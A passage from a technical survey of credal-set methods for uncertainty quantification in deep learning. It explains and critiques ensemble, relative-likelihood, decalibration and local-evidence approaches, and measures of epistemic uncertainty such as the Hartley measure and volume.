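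In the first test, the networks classified images corrupted by noise, blur, fog and other effects at five levels of severity. Caprio and colleagues discarded the predictions whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Each score below is the average of this accuracy over many thresholds and all levels of severity.

| Corrupted collection | Single network | Averaged ensemble | Credal method |
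|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.695 |

The credal method and the ensemble both perform much better than the single network, which suggests that most of the gain comes from having four networks. Keeping their predictions separate instead of averaging them adds almost 0.03 on two collections and nothing on the other two.

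In the second test, networks trained on one collection were given images from the other three, for twelve pairings in total. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Using epistemic uncertainty, the credal method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. It beat the ensemble in all twelve pairings and the single network in eleven. However, the single network often did better with its aleatoric uncertainty, and the credal method's epistemic uncertainty beat that score in only seven pairings.

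On unfamiliar data, aleatoric uncertainty also rose more than epistemic uncertainty. A network that has seen only photographs lacks knowledge about handwritten digits, so its epistemic uncertainty should rise most. From CIFAR-10 to MNIST, however, the credal method's epistemic uncertainty grew 1.8-fold on average and its aleatoric uncertainty 4.6-fold. In the opposite direction, the average epistemic uncertainty fell slightly while the aleatoric uncertainty almost tripled. Caprio and colleagues count the consistent rise in aleatoric uncertainty as an improvement over the baselines. That rise may help flag unfamiliar data, but it is poor evidence that the method separates randomness from ignorance.

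Hofman and colleagues report that the paper does not list the parameters of its priors and that its code repository is empty, so they had to choose their own. For CIFAR-10 they used ten Normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* adopted the same ten. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, this version scored 0.898 at recognising clearly unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.835 for a single Bayesian network and 0.928 for an ordinary deep ensemble, which needs no priors. On ImageNet, the credal version scored 0.823, the deep ensemble 0.820 and the single Bayesian network 0.778.

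### Whether averaging washes out ignorance

Caprio and colleagues argue that a single Bayesian neural network cannot express epistemic uncertainty about its predictions. They accept that the posterior captures epistemic uncertainty about the network's weights. But the prediction is an average over the posterior, and in their view the averaging removes that uncertainty.

Suppose half the posterior's weight settings give a cell probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. The average is (0.5, 0.5), exactly as it would be if every setting predicted (0.5, 0.5). The argument is therefore correct about the average. The Bayesian reply is to keep the second-order distribution, as Wang and colleagues do, and measure its spread. Hofman and colleagues use a standard identity for this:

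entropy of the average = average entropy of the predictions + average divergence of the predictions from their average.

The last term is the epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit in both cases. When the settings disagree, this splits into 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. When they all predict (0.5, 0.5), the whole bit is aleatoric.

Caprio and colleagues use this quantity as the epistemic uncertainty of their single-network baseline, and using it to detect unfamiliar images gave scores between 0.70 and 0.96. They also concede in a footnote that a second-order distribution can measure epistemic uncertainty. Their claim therefore holds only for Bayesians who keep just the average.

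The objection also applies to the credal method, because its fourth step averages over each posterior. Suppose two networks have different priors, but each posterior is split evenly between settings that give the first class a probability of 0.9 and settings that give it 0.1. Both networks predict (0.5, 0.5), so the credal set is a single point, even though the settings within each network disagree sharply. The set reflects only disagreement between the networks' averaged predictions.

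The credal set adds a way to represent doubt about the prior. The spread of a posterior depends on its prior, and when data are scarce, another reasonable prior might have produced a different spread. A Bayesian can put a further distribution over the priors, but Caprio and colleagues object that this still has the difficulty of expressing ignorance with a single distribution. Keeping the spread of one posterior does not answer that objection.

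### Race cars and an artificial pancreas

Caprio and colleagues used the regions in two case studies. In the first, networks predicted the path of a simulated race car from its recent positions. For the unfamiliar condition, they trained the networks on cars that kept to the centre, left or right of the track and tested them on cars that took the optimal racing line, which curves more. The journal version of *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the region contained the entire future path.

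| | 90% region | 95% region | 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lines, ensemble | 63.8% | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Familiar lines, credal method | 91.4% | 94.8% | 97.9% |
| Racing line, ensemble | 53.2% | 70.3% | 86.0% |
| Racing line, credal method | 82.5% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

The credal method came closer to the promised level in every column. On the racing line it still fell short each time, as expected, because the guarantee covers only the distributions in the set. Part of its lead comes from the size of its regions, since a union of several regions is broader than the region of one averaged distribution. An ensemble set to 99% would get about the same coverage as the credal method set to 90% or 95%. These figures do not show which of those two regions would be smaller, though the size matters for a planner that has to steer around the region.

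In the second study, a simulated artificial pancreas measured a patient's blood glucose and chose insulin doses. The networks predicted an interval for future glucose from past glucose and insulin. A controller picked doses that kept the middle of the interval near a target of 120 mg/dl and its ends away from the danger zones below 70 and above 300. The training data came from a simulated patient who never ate, while the patient in the test had meals. Caprio and colleagues built one credal set from four random seeds and another from four architectures. For each, they compared the time the patient spent in the danger zones with the time under an averaged ensemble.

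| Reduction in dangerous time | 90% region | 95% region | 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seeds | −5.8% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Four architectures | −6.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

At the 90% level, patients spent more time in danger with the credal method than with the ensemble. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the credal method is preferable when a user needs high assurance. The direction of the differences in the table fits that conclusion, but the gain shrinks between 95% and 99%, and most of the gains are below 1% and reported without a margin of error. This evidence is too weak to favor either method.

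### One ideal model and a list of designs

Credal Bayesian deep learning assumes that every problem has an ideal probability model, which is precise even if nobody knows exactly what it is. Specialists call this assumption the dogma of ideal precision. Under this assumption, the members of the credal set are candidates for the one correct model. If the set of priors contains the ideal prior and the set of likelihoods contains the ideal likelihood, the exact posteriors include the ideal posterior.

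If the ideal model is missing from the set, Caprio and colleagues rely on a theorem that the set is never farther from the ideal model than any single member is. They use it to argue that their method handles misspecification and changes between training and use better than a single network does. But as they note, the theorem follows directly from defining the distance to a set as the distance to its nearest member. Adding an absurd distribution to the set cannot increase that distance, and the vacuous set, which contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, is at distance zero from all of them. The theorem does not identify the nearest member or limit how far away it is, so it does not guarantee that the region will contain the right outcome.

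Using several architectures extends the method to the second level of ignorance, doubt about which model family to use. The laboratory could include one network that draws only straight boundaries between cell types and another that draws quadratic curves, and the credal set would show where they disagree. But someone has to specify each design, because mixing the networks only takes a weighted average of their predictions. If both give a high probability that a cell is of type A, every mixture will too.

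The experiments hardly explored this part of the method. The image and driving tests used one architecture each, and the four architectures in the pancreas study differed only in having 10, 20, 30 or 40 neurons per layer. None of the four had an input for meals. Caprio and colleagues say that credal sets "self-regulate", meaning that they widen when the priors conflict with the data. This can happen if the conflict affects the networks differently. After an unannounced meal, however, four networks that all predict glucose from past glucose and insulin may make similar errors, and the interval would then stay narrow around a wrong value.

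Every design must also use the same list of outcomes. Caprio and colleagues defend this requirement as normal, since the conclusions of any inference depend on its assumptions. They point out that an analyst of coin tosses lists heads and tails but leaves out the possibility that the coin lands on its edge or falls into a crack in the floor.

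## Building a set from ensembles and near-best models

Credal Bayesian deep learning builds its set from networks with different priors. A simpler approach starts from an ordinary ensemble, whose networks differ only in their starting weights and other random parts of training. In their benchmark, Hofman and colleagues turned a trained deep ensemble of ten networks into a credal predictor without further training.

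### The credal wrapper

*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) gives each class an interval from the smallest to the largest probability that any network assigns it. The credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities all fall within these intervals. The three networks that disagreed about one blood cell returned (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), so the intervals are [0.4, 0.6] for A, [0.2, 0.5] for B and [0.1, 0.3] for C.

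Researchers call such a set a box, and in the triangle of distributions this one is a pentagon. Three of its corners are the networks' predictions. No mixture of those predictions can produce the other two, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The convex hull, which contains only the predictions and their mixtures, always lies inside the box, and with two classes the hull and the box are identical. Here the box fills 7% of the triangle and the hull fills 4%.

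Using the hull means assuming that the true distribution is a mixture of the networks' predictions. The box requires only the weaker assumption that each class's true probability lies between two of those predictions, but it admits distributions that no trained model supports. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* states that the box is larger than necessary, but still uses it, partly because it makes measuring uncertainty easier. Finding the highest entropy in the largest possible ten-class set took 0.03 seconds on average for a box and 0.07 for a hull. The box's larger size can also help. On a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, the box contained the distribution of human answers 45% of the time, compared with 30% for the hull of an ordinary ensemble.

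A user who needs one distribution can take the intersection probability, which moves every class the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound. In the example, the lower bounds sum to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The interval widths also sum to 0.7, so 3/7 of each class's width is added to its lower bound. The result is (0.486, 0.329, 0.186), close to the plain average of (0.50, 0.33, 0.17).

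Only the most extreme predictions determine the box. Adding a fourth network can widen it but never narrow it, so its width depends partly on how many networks the laboratory trained. A related method, credal ensembling, can discard the predictions farthest from the average before taking the hull of the rest. In the example, it would first discard the second network's prediction, the only one that makes B more probable than A. Type A would then be the most probable type in every remaining distribution. Trimming keeps the set small, but it can remove disagreement that the set should represent.

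### Training networks to disagree

Credal deep ensembles, which Kaizheng Wang and others introduced in 2024, build the intervals into each network. The last layer has two outputs per class, a lower and an upper probability, so a network for three cell types would have six. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples in each batch and the lower probabilities only to those with the highest loss, usually half the batch, as if hard cases were going to be more common in future.

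But both losses fall as the correct label's probability moves towards 1, so the lower and upper bounds tend to converge. When Löhr and colleagues reimplemented the method for *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, the average interval was about 0.001 wide on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 wide on the sentence pairs. Narrow intervals are a problem when they miss the true probabilities, and on the sentence pairs the sets contained the distribution of human answers only about 0.1% of the time.

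*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduces CreDRO, a method that uses ordinary networks but trains each one for a different hypothetical future. Training assumes an adversary who reweights the training examples to make the average loss as large as possible. The weights must average 1 and none may exceed 1/δ, so the adversary does best by giving weight 1/δ to the fraction δ of examples with the highest loss, and zero to the others. Suppose four cells have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, which average 0.7. With δ = 0.5, the adversary doubles the weight of the last two and gives the others zero weight, which raises the average to 1.25.

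CreDRO applies this idea within each batch and spaces the values of δ evenly across the ensemble. With five networks and the default setting, δ is 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. In a batch of 128 cells, the networks learn from the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 cells with the highest loss, so the last network trains in the ordinary way. For a new input, CreDRO forms a box from the five predictions, as the credal wrapper does.

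The reasoning is that hard examples often belong to groups that are rare in the training data and could become more common. A cell may also have a high loss because a technician mislabelled it. When Wang and colleagues gave 10% or 20% of their training images wrong labels, choosing examples by loss still worked better than choosing them at random.

It is less clear whether the simulated futures make much difference. Wang and colleagues varied the smallest δ in the ensemble, which the user sets, and found that the ensemble detected unfamiliar images almost equally well at every value from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.9, every network learns from at least nine tenths of each batch, which is close to ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute this stability to the range of δ values within each ensemble, but at 0.9 those values barely differ. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*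 later compared CreDRO with the credal wrapper and found that they performed about equally well.

The adversary can also reweight only the cells that the laboratory already has. If young A cells are rare and hard to classify, CreDRO prepares some of its networks for a hospital where they are common. But reweighting can't produce a cell with a new stain or a cell of type D.

### Compressing the ensemble

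All of these methods run every network in the ensemble for each new input. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by training a single network, the student, to imitate the ensemble's credal sets. Ordinary distillation trains the student only on the ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement among the networks.

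For C classes, the student has 2C + 1 outputs: the C intersection probabilities, the C interval widths, and the fraction of each width that lies below the intersection probability. For the blood cell, the seven target values are the probabilities (0.486, 0.329, 0.186), the widths (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and the fraction 0.429. These values are enough to rebuild the box; type A's lower bound, for instance, is 0.486 − 0.429 × 0.2 = 0.4. The training loss combines the mismatch between the student's and the ensemble's probabilities with the squared errors in the widths and in the fraction.

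The student needs less compute than the ensemble to make a prediction, but it has to predict the width of the box. On an input unlike anything in the training data, the predictions of an ensemble's networks may diverge, which widens the box. The student has only learned how wide the box was for its training inputs, so it must extrapolate the width for the new one.

### What an ensemble's width measures

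Networks trained on the same data in the same way tend to resemble each other, because training pushes each of them towards the best fit. Löhr and colleagues cite evidence that training an ensemble without explicitly encouraging diversity makes its members less diverse. A credal set should contain every distribution that the evidence leaves plausible, but an ensemble provides only those that one training procedure happened to reach.

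Logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws straight boundaries, is an extreme case. If the classes overlap, there is normally one best-fitting model, and training finds it from any starting point. Ten copies trained on the same 30 labelled cells would therefore give identical predictions, as would ten copies trained on the same 30,000. The credal wrapper would return a single point in both cases, although a laboratory with 30 cells knows far less about where the boundary runs. Neural networks have many good solutions, so their ensembles do spread out, but nothing in the construction ties the amount of spread to the amount of evidence.

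Wang and colleagues argue that most credal predictors measure sensitivity to the randomness of training. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* goes further, claiming that the width of the set in credal predictors in general depends on the training procedure and not on the input. That is too strong, since the members of an ensemble often agree about one image and disagree about another. But in the paper's experiments, corrupting images of blood cells more severely sharply reduced accuracy while only slightly widening the sets from earlier methods.

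### Relative likelihood

A more principled approach is to define which models count as plausible before looking for them. A model's relative likelihood is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model in the hypothesis space, so it lies between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold α and keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least α. The credal set for a new input contains the predictions of all the models kept. Antonucci and Cattaneo applied this rule to naive Bayes models.

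Suppose an experiment has succeeded 6 times in 10 trials, and each model is a value θ for the probability of success. The likelihood of θ is θ^6 × (1 − θ)^4, which is highest at θ = 0.6. The relative likelihood of 0.5 is

0.5^10 / (0.6^6 × 0.4^4) = 0.000977 / 0.001194 = 0.82.

At a threshold of α = 0.9, the interval is about [0.53, 0.67], which excludes the true value of 0.5. Lowering α to 0.8 widens the interval to about [0.49, 0.70], which includes it. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* uses this example to show that a lower threshold makes the set more likely to contain the truth but less informative.

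This interval depends on the amount of data, unlike the spread of an ensemble. After 60 successes in 100 trials, the relative likelihood of 0.5 is only 0.13, and the interval at α = 0.8 shrinks to [0.57, 0.63]. Before the first trial, every value of θ has relative likelihood 1, so the set is vacuous without anyone having to choose a prior.

The user has to choose α, and its values are easy to misread. A theorem Samuel Wilks published in 1938 links relative likelihood to confidence intervals. For a single unknown probability and a large sample, the interval at α = 0.8 contains the true value only about half the time. An α of 0.95, a common setting in experiments with these methods, corresponds to about 25% confidence, while 95% confidence requires an α of about 0.15. Large neural networks usually don't meet the theorem's regularity conditions, so these figures are only a rough guide for them.

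The rule is also limited because it scores each model relative to the best one in the hypothesis space. That best model always scores 1, even if it describes the data badly, so the rule cannot be used to detect when all the models are wrong.

### Training networks to a target

No program can list every set of neural network weights that passes the threshold, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the collection with an ensemble. They first train one network as well as they can and treat it as the best-fitting model. They then train each of the other networks only until its relative likelihood reaches a target. The targets are evenly spaced from α upwards. With α = 0.8 and five networks, they are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the best network has a relative likelihood of 1. The ensemble therefore includes networks that fit the data less well but still pass the threshold, instead of five attempts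 at the best fit.

Stopping early is not enough, because the networks could all approach the best fit from the same direction. An ordinary untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so the predictions of an untrained ensemble cluster tightly at the centre of the triangle. Its credal set starts tiny and grows during training. Löhr and colleagues instead add a large constant, usually 100, to one class's output in the last layer of each network. One network starts by giving almost all the probability to A, the next to B and the next to C. The credal set then starts as the whole triangle and shrinks during training.

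This is a better representation of learning, but the width of the set still depends on the training procedure. In tests on the sentence pairs, a small starting constant produced sets that often missed the distribution of human answers. With a constant of 500, the sets for high thresholds were too wide, perhaps because some networks never reached their targets. The results stabilised at about 20 networks, but Löhr and colleagues leave open how many are needed to approximate the true set well. A finite ensemble may miss the most extreme plausible models, and the box adds distributions that no plausible model predicts.

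The accuracies of the individual networks raise a more serious doubt. Likelihood is the product of the probabilities a network gives to the correct labels across the whole training set, so with tens of thousands of images even a low threshold should be strict. A relative likelihood of 0.2 means that a network's total loss exceeds the best network's by only 1.6. Giving the correct label of one easy image a probability of 0.2 would add about that much loss. Yet on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.2, the network with the lowest target classified only 49% of test images correctly, while the best network classified 93.5% correctly. The weaker network almost certainly misclassified thousands of training images too.

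Judging by these numbers, the experiments appear to have used the average likelihood per image instead of the product in the definition. If so, more data of the same kind would not tighten the threshold. In the trials example, 0.5 would be as plausible after 60 successes in 100 as after 6 in 10. The set would then show how predictions vary among networks with a given quality of fit, but it would no longer directly reflect the amount of evidence.

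### Decalibration

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold to a single trained network. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to 1. Calibration adjusts the logits to make the probabilities more accurate. Decalibration does the reverse, to find out how far the probabilities can move before the model stops being plausible.

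The program picks one class and adds the same number t to its score for every training example. As t moves away from zero, the likelihood of the training labels eventually falls. The program finds the lowest and highest t at which the relative likelihood equals α. Adding each of these to the class's score for a new input gives the lower and upper probability of that class. The program repeats this for every class, and the resulting intervals form a box.

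Adding t to a class's score multiplies the odds of that class by e^t. Suppose a classifier that uses no features is trained on six A cells and four B cells, so it gives A odds of 1.5. At α = 0.8, the permitted shifts multiply these odds by anything from 0.65 to 1.55. The odds then range from 0.98 to 2.33 and the probability of A from 0.49 to 0.70, the same interval as for 6 successes in 10 trials.

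If a network with features has the same allowance, its intervals for new cells look like this:

| Network's probability of A | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.994 |

The shortcut's main weakness, visible in the table, is that once the training data have fixed the shifts, the interval depends only on the network's original probability. Two cells with the same prediction get the same credal set, however different they are from the training data. Suppose the network returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both the cell with 3,000 evenly split lookalikes and the cell with none. If all three types have the allowance above, both cells get the interval [0.25, 0.44] for every type. Distinguishing these two cells was a main reason to use a credal set. Decalibration can still flag unfamiliar inputs when the network happens to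 be less confident about them, but the set adds no information about the input beyond the original prediction.

The program also searches only a small family of alternative models. It cannot change which features the network detects or the shape of the boundaries between classes. Shifting several scores at once would allow more extreme probabilities within the same threshold. Hofman and colleagues prove that finding the upper bounds would still be a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. They shift one class's score at a time because finding the lower bounds generally would not be convex otherwise.

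The method needs no retraining and no access to the network's weights, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to large models for which training an ensemble is impractical. One is TabPFN, a model for data in tables, which its developers trained on many synthetic data sets. It classifies new rows using labelled rows given as input, without changing its weights. Hofman and colleagues used the credal sets to choose which rows to label next, and this improved the model's predictions more than choosing rows at random.

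Hofman and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, which compares images with written descriptions. To use it as a classifier, the user writes a short description for each label, and CLIP picks the label whose description best matches the image. In one example, CLIP misclassified a ship in a dry dock. The credal set gave wide intervals to all ten classes, with the highest ones for ship, truck and automobile. The user can change the list of labels for every image by writing new descriptions. They note that the uncertainty should then also reflect the choice of labels and wording, which their credal sets do not.

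### Counting the evidence near an input

In October 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* introduced a risk-averse decision rule and a local version of relative likelihood. This version judges distributions by how well they explain the labels of training examples similar to the new input, rather than judging networks by how well they explain the whole training set.

To judge similarity, the program uses a trained network's embedding, the list of numbers into which the network converts an input before computing the class scores. Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its embedding nearly matches that of the new input and falls towards 0 with distance. The evidence for a class, e_k(x), is the total weight of the training examples with that label, and e(x) is the total over all classes. The local estimate of each class's probability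 is its share of the evidence,

q_k = e_k(x) / e(x).

If the examples near a new cell contribute evidence of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, then e(x) is 10 and the estimate is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This amounts to counting labelled cells, as the naive credal classifier does, except that a cell can count as a fraction of one and the network determines which cells are relevant.

The method treats the evidence as if it were a set of counts. The local relative likelihood of a candidate distribution p is then the product, over all classes, of (p_k / q_k) raised to the power e_k(x). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and replacing e_k(x) with e(x) × q_k gives

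log relative likelihood = Σ e_k(x) × log(p_k / q_k) = −e(x) × Σ q_k × log(q_k / p_k).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The relative likelihood is at least α exactly when its logarithm is at least log α, so the method keeps every p for which

divergence of p from q ≤ log(1/α) / e(x).

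The plausible distributions therefore form a ball around the local estimate, where each distribution's divergence from the estimate stays below a radius inversely proportional to the evidence near the input. The program takes the smallest and largest probability of each class in the ball and forms a box from them. For a class with a local estimate of 0.6 and α = 0.8, the interval widens as follows.

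| Evidence e(x) | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | [0.57, 0.63] |
| 10 | 0.022 | [0.49, 0.70] |
| 1 | 0.22 | [0.28, 0.87] |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | [0.01, 1.00] |

As e(x) goes to zero, the radius grows without limit. Every distribution that gives all the classes positive probability has a finite divergence from q, so the ball eventually includes it. The remaining distributions lie on the edges of the triangle, and the ball comes arbitrarily close to them. The lower probability of every class approaches 0 and the upper probability approaches 1, so the credal set becomes vacuous. Even a class with no evidence has an upper probability of 1 − α^(1/e(x)), which at α = 0.8 is 0.02 when e(x) is 10, 0.2 when e(x) is 1, and 0.89 when e(x) is 0.1.

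The two cells that decalibration failed to distinguish now get different sets. The familiar cell has plenty of evidence nearby and gets a small set around the centre of the triangle, whereas the unfamiliar cell gets a set that covers nearly the whole triangle. On the corrupted images of blood cells, the sets did grow substantially as accuracy fell.

However, whether a cell counts as unfamiliar depends on the embedding. A network trained to separate A, B and C may discard features that do not help with that task. If it places a type D cell among the B cells, e(x) will be large and the program will return a small set around B. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the quality of the embeddings and that its sensitivity to them needs closer study.

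The scale of the evidence is also partly a convention. The program sets how fast weights fall with distance so that an example at the typical distance between nearest neighbours has a weight of 0.19. Doubling the range of the weighting would raise this to 0.66, so the same training cell would provide more than three times as much evidence without any new data. In the standard version, only the 200 nearest examples count, so e(x) cannot exceed 200, and even thousands of very similar examples cannot shrink the set to a point. The threshold α therefore has no fixed statistical meaning here either. The method ranks inputs by how much support they have in the training data, but the absolute width of a set depends on the designer's choices.

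The table below compares the methods, all of which also fix the list of possible outcomes. The percentages are training times relative to an ordinary ensemble, as Wang and colleagues measured them for five networks in their study of CreDRO.

| Method | What it varies | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | Random starts and other chance events in training | Training data, network design, training goal | Training and running an ensemble; no extra training if one exists |
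| Credal deep ensembles | Random starts; the share of hard examples behind the lower and upper bounds | Training data, network design, one share for all networks | An ensemble with twice the outputs; 8% more training time |
| CreDRO | Random starts; the share of hard examples each network learns from | Training data, network design | An ensemble; 5% more training time |
| Credal distillation | Nothing new; it copies the ensemble's intervals | The original ensemble and its training data | Training an ensemble and a student; running one network |
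| Relative-likelihood ensemble | The starting corner and the quality of fit | Training data, network design, α | An ensemble; 7% more training time |
| Decalibration | The score of one class at a time | One trained network, α | One network and two short searches per class |
| Local relative likelihood | The distribution at each input | One trained network's embedding, the weighting of distances, α | One network, stored embeddings and a search for similar examples at each prediction |

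## Measuring how much ignorance a set expresses

A program that refers its least certain cells to a technician has to rank them. Credal sets of different shapes have no natural order, so the program needs a measure that reduces each set to a number. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the method that produces predictions and the measure that summarises them as largely separate choices. Changing the measure can affect the results more than replacing the credal set with a distribution.

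### Four measures

The entropy difference is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. In the box around the three networks' conflicting predictions for the blood cell, the lowest entropy is 1.295 bits, at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the highest is 1.571 bits, at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the difference is about 0.28 bits. In their study of CreDRO, Wang and colleagues use this measure mainly because most other credal classifiers do.

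The generalized Hartley measure starts from a simpler case. In 1928, Ralph Hartley proposed that someone who knows only that the answer is one of n options has an uncertainty of log₂ n, which is 1 bit for two options and 2 bits for four. To extend this to a credal set, the program divides a total weight of 1 among groups of outcomes. The weight m of a group G is the part of its lower probability that smaller groups inside it do not account for:

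m(G) = lower probability of G − total weight of the smaller groups inside G

Hartley measure = Σ m(G) × log₂(number of outcomes in G).

In the example, the weights of A, B and C are their lower probabilities, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. "A or B" has a lower probability of 0.7, of which A and B account for 0.6, so its weight is 0.1. "B or C" also has a weight of 0.1, "A or C" has a weight of zero, and the remaining 0.1 goes to "A, B or C". Weight on a single type adds no uncertainty, since log₂ 1 is zero, so the total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.58, or 0.36 bits.

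*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) introduces maximum mean imprecision. In its simplest version, it is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. The largest gap here is for type B, whose probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, so the measure is 0.3.

Volume is the share of the triangle that the set fills. The table compares the four measures on the box, the smaller hull of the same predictions, the edge between corners A and B (which rules out only type C), and the vacuous set.

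| Measure | Hull | Box | Edge from A to B | Whole triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference (bits) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Generalized Hartley (bits) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 4% | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The hull and the box have the same lower and upper probabilities for every event, so they have the same Hartley measure and the same maximum mean imprecision. Maximum mean imprecision also reaches its maximum on the edge, because the probability of A already runs from 0 to 1 there. Ruling out type C therefore leaves it unchanged, but lowers the Hartley measure from 1.58 bits to 1.

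### Where entropy and volume mislead

With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval for the probability of one of them. Suppose one cell gets the interval [0.5, 1] for type A and another gets [0, 1], the vacuous set. Both intervals have an entropy difference of 1 bit, because both contain 0.5, where the entropy is 1 bit, and 1, where it is zero. Yet [0, 1] is twice as wide. The Hartley measure equals the interval's width with two outcomes, so it gives 0.5 and 1. The entropy difference has the same fault with more classes. In the triangle of distributions over three classes, the line from the centre to one corner has the same entropy difference as the whole triangle.

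The entropy difference also depends on where the interval lies. It is 0.03 bits for [0.4, 0.6] and 0.72 bits for [0.8, 1], which is equally wide. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find this counter-intuitive, because an interval near the edge leaves less doubt about what to predict. Type A is the best guess for every probability in [0.8, 1], but for [0.4, 0.6] the best guess depends on the true probability. They grant that the entropy difference is still meaningful as a measure of how unsure the learner is about the randomness of the outcome. It is small for [0.4, 0.6] because the learner knows that the outcome is close to a coin toss.

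With two outcomes, volume is the length of the interval and has no such trouble. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) shows that volume stops being a good measure when there are more than two. A set with fewer dimensions than the space of distributions has zero volume, however long it is, which is why the edge in the table scores zero. The convex hull of an ensemble's ten predictions has at most nine dimensions, while the space of distributions over 100 classes has 99, so the hull's volume is zero no matter how much the networks disagree.

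Measuring flat sets by their length creates new problems. As a triangle gets thinner, its area shrinks towards zero, but when it collapses into a segment, the value jumps to the segment's length. A set can also get a smaller value than one of its subsets. For example, a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.025, but its base alone has a length of 0.5.

Sale and colleagues also prove that most of a set's volume lies near its boundary when there are many classes. Shrinking a set by 10% in every direction removes 10% of its volume with two classes, 19% with three, 61% with ten, and more than 99.99% with 100. Two laboratories that draw the boundary of the same set slightly differently could therefore report very different amounts of ignorance.

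### What a measure should satisfy

Researchers usually justify a measure by checking it against a list of axioms. The versions below are for measures of epistemic uncertainty.

| Property | Requirement | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The value lies between zero and a fixed maximum | None of the four measures |
| Continuity | A small change in the set changes the value only slightly | Volume, if flat sets count by length |
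| Monotonicity | Adding distributions never lowers the value | Volume, if flat sets count by length; the lowest entropy on its own |
| Consistency | A single distribution scores zero | The highest entropy on its own |
| Additivity | The uncertainty about two independent questions is the sum of the two uncertainties | Volume |
| Shift invariance | Moving the set without reshaping it leaves the value unchanged | Entropy difference |

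Another common axiom, subadditivity, requires that the uncertainty about two questions together never exceed the sum of their separate uncertainties. Chau and colleagues report that the Hartley measure satisfies all the standard axioms, which do not include shift invariance. They prove that maximum mean imprecision always satisfies the first four axioms in the table, and that it satisfies the two about combined questions under extra conditions. They also list the entropy difference as failing monotonicity, but it cannot fail when one set contains the other, because extra members can only raise the highest entropy or lower the lowest. The difference can, however, stay the same while the set doubles in width.

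Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that the additivity axiom is less relevant for a program that predicts one label at a time. They also doubt the common practice of splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts that add up to it. The usual measure of the total is the highest entropy in the set. For the vacuous set over three types, both this entropy and the Hartley measure are 1.58 bits. Subtracting the Hartley measure from the total leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, which would imply that a learner who knows nothing about a cell knows that chance plays no part in its type. Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest reading this zero as a lower bound on the randomness.

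Their experiments support these criticisms. They trained random forests of 100 trees on nine two-class data sets, let the forests decline to classify the most uncertain cases, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over 100 runs. All the measures worked well except the entropy difference and the highest entropy minus the Hartley measure, both of which are calculated by subtraction.

### Many classes

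The Hartley measure's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. With K classes there are 2^K groups of outcomes, and a program has to go through the subgroups of each one. This takes about 3^K steps, which is 59,049 for ten classes, 3.5 billion for twenty, and too many to be feasible for a hundred.

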